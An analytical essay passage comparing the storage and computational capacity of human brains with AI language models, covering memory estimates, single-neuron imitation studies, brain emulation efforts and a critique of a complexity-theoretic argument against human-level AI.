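At two bits per second, someone awake 16 hours a day for 80 years would store 3.4 × 10⁹ bits, or about 420 megabytes. Merkle gives Landauer's lifetime total as somewhat over 10⁹ bits and considers it accurate only to within a factor of ten. Two bits per second is plausible given Zheng and Meister's figure of 4.9 bits per second for someone memorising binary digits as fast as possible.

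Merkle contrasts this with a much earlier estimate of 10²⁰ bits by the mathematician John von Neumann, who counted all the nerve impulses in a lifetime. That count measures how much information passes through the brain, not how much it stores.

### Why the two estimates disagree

Part of the gap comes from what Landauer's tests leave out. They compared people who had studied the material with people who hadn't, which excludes everything both groups already knew, such as how to understand English or recognise a face. Landauer also didn't measure physical skills such as riding a bicycle, an example Merkle mentions. Skills like these may take up far more memory than facts do. But to fill even 59 terabytes in 80 years, a person would have to learn nearly 200,000 bits every second, day and night, which is about 100,000 times Landauer's rate. The optic nerve could deliver information that fast,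 but nobody has measured learning near that rate.

Redundancy probably explains more of it. A spike that reaches a synapse often fails to release any chemical signal, so one spike reveals very little about the synapse's strength. Bartol and colleagues calculated that if a synapse responds to one spike in ten, it takes 1,306 spikes to average out this randomness to within 8.3 per cent, or almost 22 minutes at one spike per second. People recognise a face in less than a second, so the brain can't be averaging that many spikes from each synapse. It could combine signals from many synapses instead, but if a thousand of them hold the same information, the amount of separate information falls a thousandfold.

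*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* similarly distinguishes the most a synapse could store, found by counting its possible states, from what a brain can retrieve. Only an observer who could inspect the synapse directly would recover the full amount, whereas a brain has to retrieve memories through spikes. New memories may also overwrite old ones when synapses have a limited number of strengths, but this doesn't have to reduce capacity much. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculate that with realistic numbers of synapses per neuron, such synapses can store about as much as ones whose strengths vary without limit.

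Synapses may also store information jointly. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* finds this in a mathematical model of a memory network. For example, one bit could depend on whether two synapses have the same strength, so it couldn't be read from either synapse alone. Multiplying the number of synapses by the bits each can store still gives an upper limit on how much information their strengths can hold, but it doesn't show how much they do hold.

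Finally, much of the variation in synapses may not be memory. Some of it could reflect how the brain grew or how active a cell has been overall. Samavat and colleagues found that spine heads use the available sizes with 89 per cent efficiency, meaning they are spread fairly evenly across those sizes. That doesn't show that the sizes record anything useful, because a hard disk full of random digits uses all of its capacity.

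To match a person's performance on tasks, a machine therefore probably needs to store more than Landauer's figure, because it needs skills as well as facts, but much less than 59 terabytes. The brain could store even more than 590 terabytes, because that figure covers only the strengths of synapses. When a neuron grows a new synapse, its choice of target can also store information. Choosing one of 1,000 possible neighbours can store log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, about twice as many as the synapse's strength stores.

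### What the genome can specify

The human genome is about 3.1 billion letters long. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits, and the whole genome takes 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or 775 megabytes. That is less than one bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming a synapse's target among 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons takes about 36 bits, so a genome used only for this could list the targets of about 170 million synapses, fewer than two in every million.

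Genes can determine much of the brain's structure through general rules. A rule that cells of one type connect to nearby cells of another type could set up billions of synapses with very little information, just as a short program can print a very long pattern. Foals can stand within hours of birth, so inherited structure can be elaborate. The limit applies to details that don't follow from a compact rule, which have to come from experience or chance.

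Genes can account for at most one part in 76,000 of the 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits in the lower synapse count, so they explain almost none of the gap between the two estimates. The rest of the bits must be learning that Landauer's tests missed, or else repeated copies of the same information or accidents of growth, neither of which a machine needs to reproduce.

### How much AI models store

An AI model's closest equivalent to a synapse count is its number of parameters. Developers of open models publish this number, but the companies behind the leading closed models don't. The largest open model tested in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) is DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. Another, Kimi K2.5, has one trillion.

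Li, who works at the company Pine AI, estimates the hidden numbers from how many obscure facts a model knows. He wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, such as the founding year of a little-known museum, and tested 93 open models of known size. Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points. He then worked backwards from the scores of closed models:

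| Model | Estimated parameters | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |

These estimates are very rough. Only two of the open models used for calibration have more than one trillion parameters, so estimates above that size are more uncertain than the stated ranges. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, is only 236 billion parameters, about a quarter of its estimate for the older Opus 4.5. Li attributes this gap to more frequent refusals by Opus 4.8.

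*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a parameter can store by training small language models on random sequences of tokens. Random data contains no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits were still needed to write down the sequences using the model, and subtracted this from the original total to get the amount memorised. As they increased the amount of data, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

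The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter may not hold for all models. Morris and colleagues measured it in models with at most 20 million parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is about 80,000 times larger than the largest of these. They also call the figure a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to use the parameters. For facts, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that models stored about two bits per parameter when training showed them each fact 1,000 times, but only one bit when it showed them each fact 100 times.

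Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether models store a fixed amount of information per parameter. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times. The width a model needed to memorise all the facts grew only with the logarithm of their number, but this result leaves out the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary, which grew along with the number of facts. A parameter stored in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits of information, so much of what the larger models learned must be in that table. The experiment is good evidence that earlier studies trained their models too little, but it doesn't remove the limit on what each parameter can hold.

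### Comparing like with like

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could memorise 5.8 × 10¹² bits, or 720 gigabytes. Whether that is more than a brain can store depends on which estimate of the brain's capacity we use.

| Measure | Human brain | Model with 1.6 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections or parameters | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Bits in their possible strengths or values | 59–590 terabytes | 3.2 terabytes, at 16 bits each |
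| Information that tests can recover | a few hundred megabytes | 720 gigabytes |

The brain stores roughly 20 to 200 times as much as the model on the physical measure, but the model stores more than 1,000 times as much as the brain when measured by what tests can recover. Comparing synaptic states with memorised bits, or parameters with Landauer's figure, would mix the two measures. Even the comparison in the last row is inexact, because Morris and colleagues trained their models for a million steps to fill them with data, whereas Landauer's volunteers studied the material briefly.

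Even if every synaptic bit mattered, storage would not be a serious obstacle. About thirty 20-terabyte hard drives could hold the higher figure of 590 terabytes, although a machine that used this information quickly would need much faster and more expensive memory.

People often ignore these distinctions and count one parameter as one synapse, which is only a convention, since nobody has measured how many parameters are equivalent to a synapse. By this count, DeepSeek V4 Pro is between 0.16 and 1.6 per cent of the size of a human brain. A computer reads a parameter exactly, whereas the effect of a synapse varies from one spike to the next. A synapse may also do more than multiply a signal by a number, depending on its position on the dendrite.

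Computers can reuse parameters in a way that brains can't. An image-recognition network can apply the same few parameters at every position in a picture, so it needs to store the parameters for detecting an edge only once. The brain has no known way of sharing one synapse's strength across the visual field, so it needs separate synapses for each part of the field. A network could therefore do tasks like this with far fewer parameters than the number of synapses the brain uses for them.

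The storage a task requires also depends on whether it consists of facts or skills. A fact such as a museum's founding year has to be stored because reasoning can't produce it. Li found no detectable increase over time in how many such facts open models of a given size store. Skills can be compressed much further. Li cites an estimate that ability per parameter on standard benchmarks doubles about every 3.5 months, so that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023.

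## How much of the brain's biological detail matters

Counting one parameter as one synapse treats a neuron as if it adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Real neurons are much more complicated, so critics argue that the usual estimates of the computing needed to match a brain are too low. Carlsmith's guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for example, allows only about 12,000 FLOP/s for each of 86 billion neurons. The objection holds only if a neuron's input-output function is hard to reproduce and matching the brain's abilities requires reproducing it closely.

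### Networks that imitate one neuron

Much of a neuron's complexity comes from its dendrites. Many synapses there use NMDA receptors, channels that open fully only if a chemical signal arrives while the voltage across the membrane is already raised. One input alone has little effect through these channels, but several arriving together on the same branch can raise the voltage enough to open them. The cell's response is then much larger than the sum of the effects each input would have alone.

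To measure how complex a single neuron's computation is, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron. The model represents a rat's pyramidal cell, the main kind of excitatory neuron in the cortex. It divides the dendrites into small compartments and includes 12 types of ion channel. The researchers sent random spikes to the model's synapses and recorded when it fired. They then trained the networks to predict from the same spikes whether the model cell would fire in each millisecond.

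They first tested the method on a much simpler model, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time and fires when the total reaches a threshold. An artificial network with a single hidden unit imitated this model almost perfectly. Imitating the detailed pyramidal cell took seven layers with 128 units each. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

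The researchers judged each network by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen millisecond in which the cell fires than to one in which it doesn't. A perfect network scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The seven-layer network scored 0.991. Accuracy would be a poor measure because spikes are rare. If a cell fires once a second, a network that never predicts a spike is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

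According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021), most of the successful networks had about 1,000 artificial neurons. London warned that this doesn't make a biological neuron 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one. He and his colleagues describe their measure as an upper bound, since their training method may have missed a much smaller network that does equally well.

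*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) later described smaller networks that met the same standard of accuracy for the same simulated cell. The researchers designed these networks to work more like a neuron. The original network has no memory, so it must reprocess a long stretch of past input for each prediction. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron keeps a set of internal values that fade slowly, and about 20 of these were enough to reach that accuracy. A second version also adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses on each branch before combining the branches.

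| Network that imitates the cell | Adjustable parameters |
|---|---|
| Original seven-layer network | 9.2 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,000 |

The 9.2 million figure comes from *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, which also notes that the original design performs nearly as well with four layers as with seven. The simulated cell is the same in every row, so the thousandfold difference comes entirely from how well each network's design suits the task. The number of layers or parameters is therefore a poor measure of the neuron's complexity.

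We can use these sizes to estimate roughly how much computing power is needed, assuming that each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond. The original network needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to imitate one neuron, and the smallest needs about 1.6 × 10⁷. Even the smaller figure is about 1,400 times what Carlsmith's guess works out to per neuron. The objection would therefore be serious if a machine had to imitate every neuron to the millisecond. But most of the brain's neurons are small granule cells in the cerebellum, which typically have only about four short dendrites and are probably much easier to imitate than a large pyramidal cell.

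The same experiments also suggest that much biological detail is unnecessary. Running the detailed model involves solving thousands of equations for the voltages and channels along the dendrites. The seven-layer network produces nearly the same spikes and runs several orders of magnitude faster. So even if the timing of every spike matters, a machine doesn't have to track every ion channel to reproduce that timing.

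### Human neurons compared with rat neurons

Human pyramidal cells are larger than those of rats and have longer, more branched dendrites. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, the preprint of a study that appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2026, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues tested whether these differences make the human cells' input-output functions harder to imitate. They built computer models of 12 human and 12 rat neurons, three from each of four levels of the cortex in each species.

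Instead of looking for the smallest network that could imitate each cell, the researchers used a network of fixed size, with three layers of 128 units, and measured how well it did. They converted its AUC into a Functional Complexity Index:

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9)).

The denominator is always 2. The index is 0 for a cell that the network imitates with an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for a cell with an AUC of 0.9. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. The individual scores in *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data released with the published paper, range from 0.19 to 0.25 for the rat cells and from 0.31 to 0.43 for the human cells, so the two groups don't overlap.

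The average index of 0.38 for human neurons corresponds to an AUC of about 0.994, and the average of 0.22 for rat neurons to about 0.997. The index is logarithmic, so these averages don't mean that a human neuron is 1.7 times as complex as a rat neuron. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, the network would rate the wrong one as more likely to contain the spike about six times in a thousand for a typical human cell and three times in a thousand for a typical rat cell. The difference is consistent, but a fairly small network still imitates both kinds of cell well.

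The total surface area of the dendrites was the best single predictor of the index, accounting for 74 per cent of its variation. Aizenbud and colleagues suggest this is because distant parts of a large dendritic tree can process their inputs partly independently. It may also be because the researchers placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on every micrometre of dendrite, so larger cells had more inputs. A network of fixed size would probably perform worse with more inputs, whatever the cell did with them.

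The researchers also searched for combinations of features that predicted the index. Adding the longest branch between two forks raised the share from 74 to 81 per cent, and four features together reached 88 per cent. They note that 23 features explain the index completely, but almost any 23 features would, because an equation with 23 adjustable weights and a constant can fit any 24 numbers. The smaller combinations may also look better than they are, because the researchers chose them from 58 features and had only 24 cells to test them on.

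The scores depended on synapses as well as size. When all 24 cells had rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher on average, but by less. Human synapses pass more current, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Giving the cells one of these properties raised their scores slightly, and giving them both raised the scores much more.

A different test network would give different values, but the ranking of the cells stayed about the same when the researchers tried networks with two and seven layers. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review by the same group, similarly reports that one human cell was harder to imitate than one rat cell at every network depth tested.

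In this study and the earlier one by Beniaguev and colleagues, the networks imitated computer models of neurons rather than recordings of living cells. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, made this point to Quanta Magazine. Nobody can yet record the full input-output function of a real neuron, so real neurons may be more complex than the models. Aizenbud and colleagues also left voltage-sensitive sodium and calcium channels out of the model dendrites, because good measurements from human cells are scarce. We don't know whether adding these channels would widen or narrow the gap between the species.

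Hebrew University's announcement of the study, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* (2026), suggests in its title that complex neurons explain human intelligence. The study can't establish this because it compares only two species, which also differ in body size, brain size and number of neurons, and it doesn't test what the complexity is used for.

### Whether a part that is hard to imitate does useful work

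Idan Segev, who co-wrote both studies, called a single human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device" in a statement quoted in Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons*. But something can be very hard to imitate without doing much useful computing. A pan of boiling water does no useful computing, yet predicting the position of every bubble in it would take an enormous amount of calculation.

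Carlsmith makes a similar point with a computer chip. The V100 has about 20 billion transistors, which can each switch about a billion times per second. Counting each switch as one FLOP would give an estimate of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip delivers only about 10¹⁴. The estimate is about 200,000 times too high because one multiplication takes many transistors, and other transistors move data or control the chip.

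Engineers design transistors so that small variations in current don't affect the result, which is why we can ignore those details in a chip. We have no reason to expect evolution to have separated physical detail from computation so neatly in the brain. If some feature of dendrites happened to improve an animal's behaviour, natural selection could have favoured it. The comparison with chips shows that counting small physical events can hugely overestimate the amount of computation, but not whether it does so for neurons.

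Some of what dendrites can do looks useful. In another test, Beniaguev and colleagues simulated a single dendritic branch with nine synapses. Spikes arriving in sequence from the tip towards the cell body affected the cell body differently from the same spikes in reverse order. A cell could use this difference to detect the direction of a moving object. A network with only four hidden units could imitate the branch, so reproducing this ability takes little computation.

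Another question is whether complicated neurons do anything that a larger number of simple ones couldn't. Anthony Zador told Quanta that it was an open question whether AI built from neuron-like units would have a computational advantage. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) examines this using networks of ELM neurons whose complexity can be adjusted. When the total number of parameters is fixed, a network with more complex neurons must have fewer of them, and the paper reports a trade-off between the complexity of the neurons and their number. This suggests that a machine could at least partly make up for simpler units by having more of them.

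### What groups of neurons show

Researchers can also test how simple a model can be and still predict recordings from many neurons at once. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) discusses a recent analysis that used a model to predict whether a neuron is active from the activity of relatively few others at the same moment. In the model, each of those other neurons contributes separately, and combinations of them have no additional effect. The model accounted for more than 90 per cent of the uncertainty about a neuron's activity in recordings from mice, and 62 per cent in recordings from the worm *C. elegans*.

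Dehghani argues that such results don't show that neurons themselves are simple. He illustrates this with an imaginary cell that has two branches, each with three inputs. The cell fires with a probability of 6 per cent at rest, 46 per cent if all three inputs on one branch are active and 86 per cent if all six are. A model that considers each input separately captures only 55 per cent of the information the inputs carry about the cell's firing. The same kind of model captures 81 per cent of the information in a summary of each branch, and 99 per cent of the information in a single value at the cell body. The percentage rises, even though the cell is the same, because each summary discards some of the information about combinations of inputs.

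The 90 per cent in the mouse result is a share of all the uncertainty about the neuron's activity, while the imaginary cell's percentages are shares of the information that survives at each level. The example therefore doesn't account for the mouse result, and the model must be predicting well. But predicting a neuron's activity from that of other neurons at the same moment is different from working out its output from its inputs. On a rainy day, we can guess whether someone has an umbrella by looking at other people in the street, even though those people didn't influence the decision to bring one. Similarly, one neuron's activity can help predict another's because they share an input, but a machine would still have to compute how they respond to that input.

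The combined activity of many neurons is also often low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers describe most of it. We would need 100 numbers to describe the activity of 100 independent neurons at any moment, but if the neurons rise and fall together in a few patterns, we need only the strength of each pattern. Patrick Sadtler, Aaron Batista and colleagues reported in 2014 that ten patterns captured most of the shared activity of about 90 recording channels in each monkey's motor cortex while the monkey controlled a cursor on a screen. The monkeys quickly learned new ways of controlling the cursor that used these patterns, but struggled with ways that required new patterns.

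Low-dimensional activity suggests that much of what an individual neuron does is redundant or averaged out. If so, a machine could reproduce the patterns without copying each cell. However, moving a cursor on a flat screen is a simple task, and simple tasks may need only a few patterns. In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice while showing the mice 2,800 photographs, and found no small set of patterns that captured the responses. Each further pattern accounted for a little less of the responses, but the total kept growing. Even where a few numbers are enough to describe the activity, producing the right numbers may take a lot of computing.

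### Emulation as a test

Researchers can test more directly which details matter by building a model of a whole brain, leaving some details out and seeing whether it still behaves like the animal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulations, which give the same outputs as the brain by any method, from emulations, which also reproduce the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail.

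They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one. By this definition, the networks that imitate single neurons are simulations, and matching a person's task performance requires only a simulation.

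The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models based on this map and connected to a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours. The models don't yet reproduce everything the worm does, even though its nervous system is tiny and biologists have had the map for 40 years.

One reason is that a map shows which neurons touch but not what effect they have on one another. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the map. Some neurons also influenced others by releasing chemicals that travel through the surrounding tissue, a route the map doesn't show.

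Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each model neuron is the simple leaky, threshold type that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated with a single hidden unit. The number of synapses in a connection sets its strength, and the chemical that the neuron releases determines whether it excites or inhibits. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar in real flies and help start feeding. It also made correct predictions about how flies groom their antennae.

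The fly model's success with feeding and grooming is some of the best evidence that a crude model of each neuron can be enough. The model leaves out the shapes of the dendrites, direct electrical connections between cells and the fly's internal state, such as hunger. But feeding and grooming depend on fairly short paths from the senses to the muscles, so they are a weaker test than learning a route or choosing a mate, where slower chemical signals and changes in synapses probably matter more.

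Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues took a different approach to modeling the fly's visual system in the same year. The map of connections left many properties of the neurons unknown, so they estimated the missing values by training the model to detect motion. The model agreed with many earlier measurements of real neurons, although it wasn't trained on recordings of neural activity. In this case, the wiring and the task together made up for a lot of missing biological detail.

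In 2025, researchers including Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, another author of the report, used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. A group led by Jianfeng Feng at Fudan University had already simulated a network with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, but with fewer synapses than the lowest estimate for a person. Nobody has mapped the connections in a whole human brain, so the group used brain scans to estimate how strongly brain regions are connected.

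These projects show that computers can run networks of roughly the right size, but not that the networks can do what a mouse or a person does, because the detailed wiring comes largely from statistical estimates. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the simulations approaching human scale as feasibility studies with simplified biology. They report that memory and the speed of connections between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does. They also report that most models still leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust the activity of large groups of neurons.

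The report concludes that researchers still don't know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Candidates include electrical connections between neurons, particular proteins, glial cells and neuromodulators. Some experts think copying the brain neuron by neuron would be enough, while others think a model might have to include individual molecules.

Existing data can't settle how much biological detail a brain model needs. No method has recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once, so researchers have no complete record to check a model against. Many different settings of a model also often fit the same recordings equally well. When a model of the worm fails, it may lack a necessary mechanism, or it may have the right mechanisms but the wrong synapse strengths. Adding detail can make the cause of a failure harder to identify, because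 each new mechanism adds values that researchers must measure.

The report therefore recommends starting with small animals and collecting the wiring, activity and molecular details from the same individuals. It also calls for experiments that switch particular neurons on or off, because a model that fits past recordings may still fail when something changes. If researchers can build a model of a worm that passes such tests, they can remove one mechanism at a time to find out which ones it needs. The results might not apply to people, because mechanisms that barely affect how a worm crawls could matter a great deal in a brain that learns a language.

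## Whether a mind of finite complexity can be found by training

A faithful model of a brain is only one way to build a machine that matches it, and most AI developers train a network instead. They don't have to know which details of a neuron matter, but the training has to produce a good program. Some cognitive scientists argue that it never will, even though they accept that thinking is a form of computation.

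Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a formal version of this argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They grant that such a system is possible in principle, but argue that this does not make it feasible in practice.

### The AI-by-Learning problem

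The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who is trying to find a program that behaves in a human-like way. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Such a program is certain to exist, and Ingenia can use any learning method that exists or ever will. Ingenia can also collect error-free examples that each pair a situation with something a person might do in it.

To make this precise, van Rooij and colleagues write each situation as a string of *n* bits and each behaviour as a string of *m* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. Someone who picks a behaviour at random has a probability of |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| of picking a human-like one. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than *K* bits, for which

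Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The learning method only has to succeed with probability *δ*(*n*). Both *ε* and *δ* can be small, as long as they are "non-negligible", meaning they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some polynomial in *n*. For instance, 1/*n*² is non-negligible, while 1/2ⁿ is negligible. With situations of 100 bits, the first is one in 10,000 and the second is about one in 10³⁰. So the program only has to beat random guessing by a small margin, and the method only has to produce such a program occasionally.

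Even so, this problem is intractable according to the paper's main result, the Ingenia Theorem. The difficulty is in finding the program, since the theorem still holds if every program Ingenia considers would run quickly.

Intractability here depends on a widely held assumption. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as jigsaws and sudokus. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would lead to a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, even among methods that use random numbers, but nobody has proved this.

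### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve one problem quickly could also solve another that researchers already know to be hard. Here the hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance, and van Rooij and colleagues take its intractability from a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara.

Suppose a device prints endless questions, each with a yes-or-no answer. Someone promises that either a short, fast program can answer every question correctly, or no program that short can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to work out which is true.

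Even a few thousand examples may not reveal whether a device follows a simple rule. Suppose the device produces its answers with a good cipher and a secret key of 200 bits. A short program that contains the key can predict every answer, but to anyone without the key, the answers look like coin tosses, and there are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ keys to try.

Now suppose that somebody has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. That person could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

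1. Treat each question as a situation and its answer as the behaviour, so that random guessing is right half the time.
2. Give the learning method a supply of examples and let it produce a program within the length limit.
3. Test that program on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If the best program clearly beats 50 per cent, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that none does.

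The learning method must sometimes find a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, and it can't produce one if no short program beats chance. Suppose it succeeds in one run out of 100, and its successful programs are right 51 per cent of the time. The probability that 1,000 runs all fail is then about one in 23,000. A million fresh examples are more than enough to distinguish a score of 51 per cent from one of 50 per cent.

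If the learning method were fast, all these steps would be fast, and the procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules that out, so there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

### From the theorem to human-level AI

Van Rooij and colleagues say that nobody can claim human-level AI is inevitable without a tractable procedure for finding it, and that their theorem rules out such a procedure. They consider any system built in the next few decades at best a "decoy", which seems human-like only because researchers haven't tested it rigorously. They also apply the result to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They argue that building these separately wouldn't help, because if engineers could build the parts and join them quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole.

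Some of their public statements go further. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, Olivia Guest says there will never be enough computing power to create human-level AI by machine learning, because natural resources would run out long before anyone got close.

The theorem doesn't supply that figure, because it concerns how the work grows as situations get longer, not how much work any particular length takes. A method whose running time doubles with each extra bit might take a microsecond or a billion years at the length that matters for human life. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues more generally that complexity theory mainly describes how deterministic, fully general methods behave in the limit. The Ingenia Theorem avoids part of this objection because it also covers methods that use chance and succeed only slightly, but it still concerns a fully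 general method and situations that can grow without limit.

There is also a problem with van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 letters. Even if a trillion of them were suitable replies to a given question, a random string would be suitable only about once in 2 × 10¹⁶ tries. A chatbot that replied suitably to one question in a thousand would do far better than chance, and current chatbots do much better than that.

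Success with ordinary questions doesn't meet the definition, because "non-negligible" describes what happens as *n* grows without limit. But then failure at some vast *n* wouldn't show that a machine falls short of people at the lengths people deal with.

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, raises a more basic objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. In 2026, the journal that had published the theorem also published his criticism.

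Guerzhoy focuses on the distribution the examples come from, meaning how likely each pair of situation and behaviour is. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with examples from human behaviour, but in their reduction the examples come from whatever device the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. A learning method that works on human behaviour might fail on a device whose rule is hidden by a cipher, and then it wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof therefore needs a method that succeeds on any distribution. The paper's appendix does require this, but Guerzhoy points out that the result is then about learning in general. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some rules are easy to follow but can't be learned quickly from examples.

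Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A record of people playing chess, for instance, almost always follows the rules of chess, and photographs have regular structure at every scale. Guerzhoy compares the proof to arguing that a particular logic puzzle must be hard because puzzles of its general type are. Suppose a host wants a guest list that satisfies a set of conditions such as "Ann comes or Bob stays away". There is a fast method that works for every set if each condition mentions only two people, but no such method is known if each can mention three.

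He also shows that the same proof would rule out learning tasks that machines can already do. Nothing in its mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and conclude that no machine can learn to label them, although a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would apply equally to the trivial task of sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

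I think an even simpler argument supports his point. For any one distribution, a learning method that ignores the examples and prints the right program succeeds at once. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a program for human behaviour exists, and they let Ingenia use any conceivable method, so this one is allowed. Nobody knows which program it would print, and the theorem doesn't address the practical question of how engineers could find a method suited to human behaviour.

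A method suited to one kind of data has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Reusing the same parameters across a picture, for example, builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same anywhere, so the network needs fewer examples. Van Rooij seems to have allowed for such assumptions, which engineers make whenever they design a network. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, she presented the theorem in early 2024 as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

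Guerzhoy is unconvinced by one possible repair to the proof. The argument is that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including a cipher, so their behaviour must include patterns that are impossible to learn from examples. But people usually need pen and paper for a long calculation, and learning gets much easier if the examples include the written steps. If the examples leave out the steps and the secret key, learning may be impossible, but the problem is no longer interesting. A machine that failed at it would be no worse than a human, because a person who saw only the encrypted messages couldn't learn the key either.

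Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable, and he leaves open whether their proof could be repaired. Repairing it would require a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough to prove theorems about, which nobody has. He also rejects their claim that the ideal conditions make their result a lower limit on the real difficulty. Perfect data makes Ingenia's task easier than an engineer's, but having to handle every possible distribution may make it harder.

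I think his objection is decisive against the theorem as a proof about human-level AI, but the search might still be too hard in practice. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) suggests why general hardness results are a poor guide to whether it is. It argues that AI and other advances have already delivered most of the benefits people expected from fast methods for every NP problem, while our codes remain unbroken. Ciphers are hard to break because people design them to hide their patterns, which isn't true of most things we want machines to learn.

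### Explaining minds and matching them

Much of the 2024 paper addresses a different question, whether building a machine that behaves like a person would explain how people think. It calls the idea that it would "makeism" and rejects it. An article from Radboud University on Guest and van Rooij's views uses the example of tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone knew what caused them. This is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind. But sailors can use the tables without the theory, and matching human task performance is closer to predicting the tides than to explaining them.

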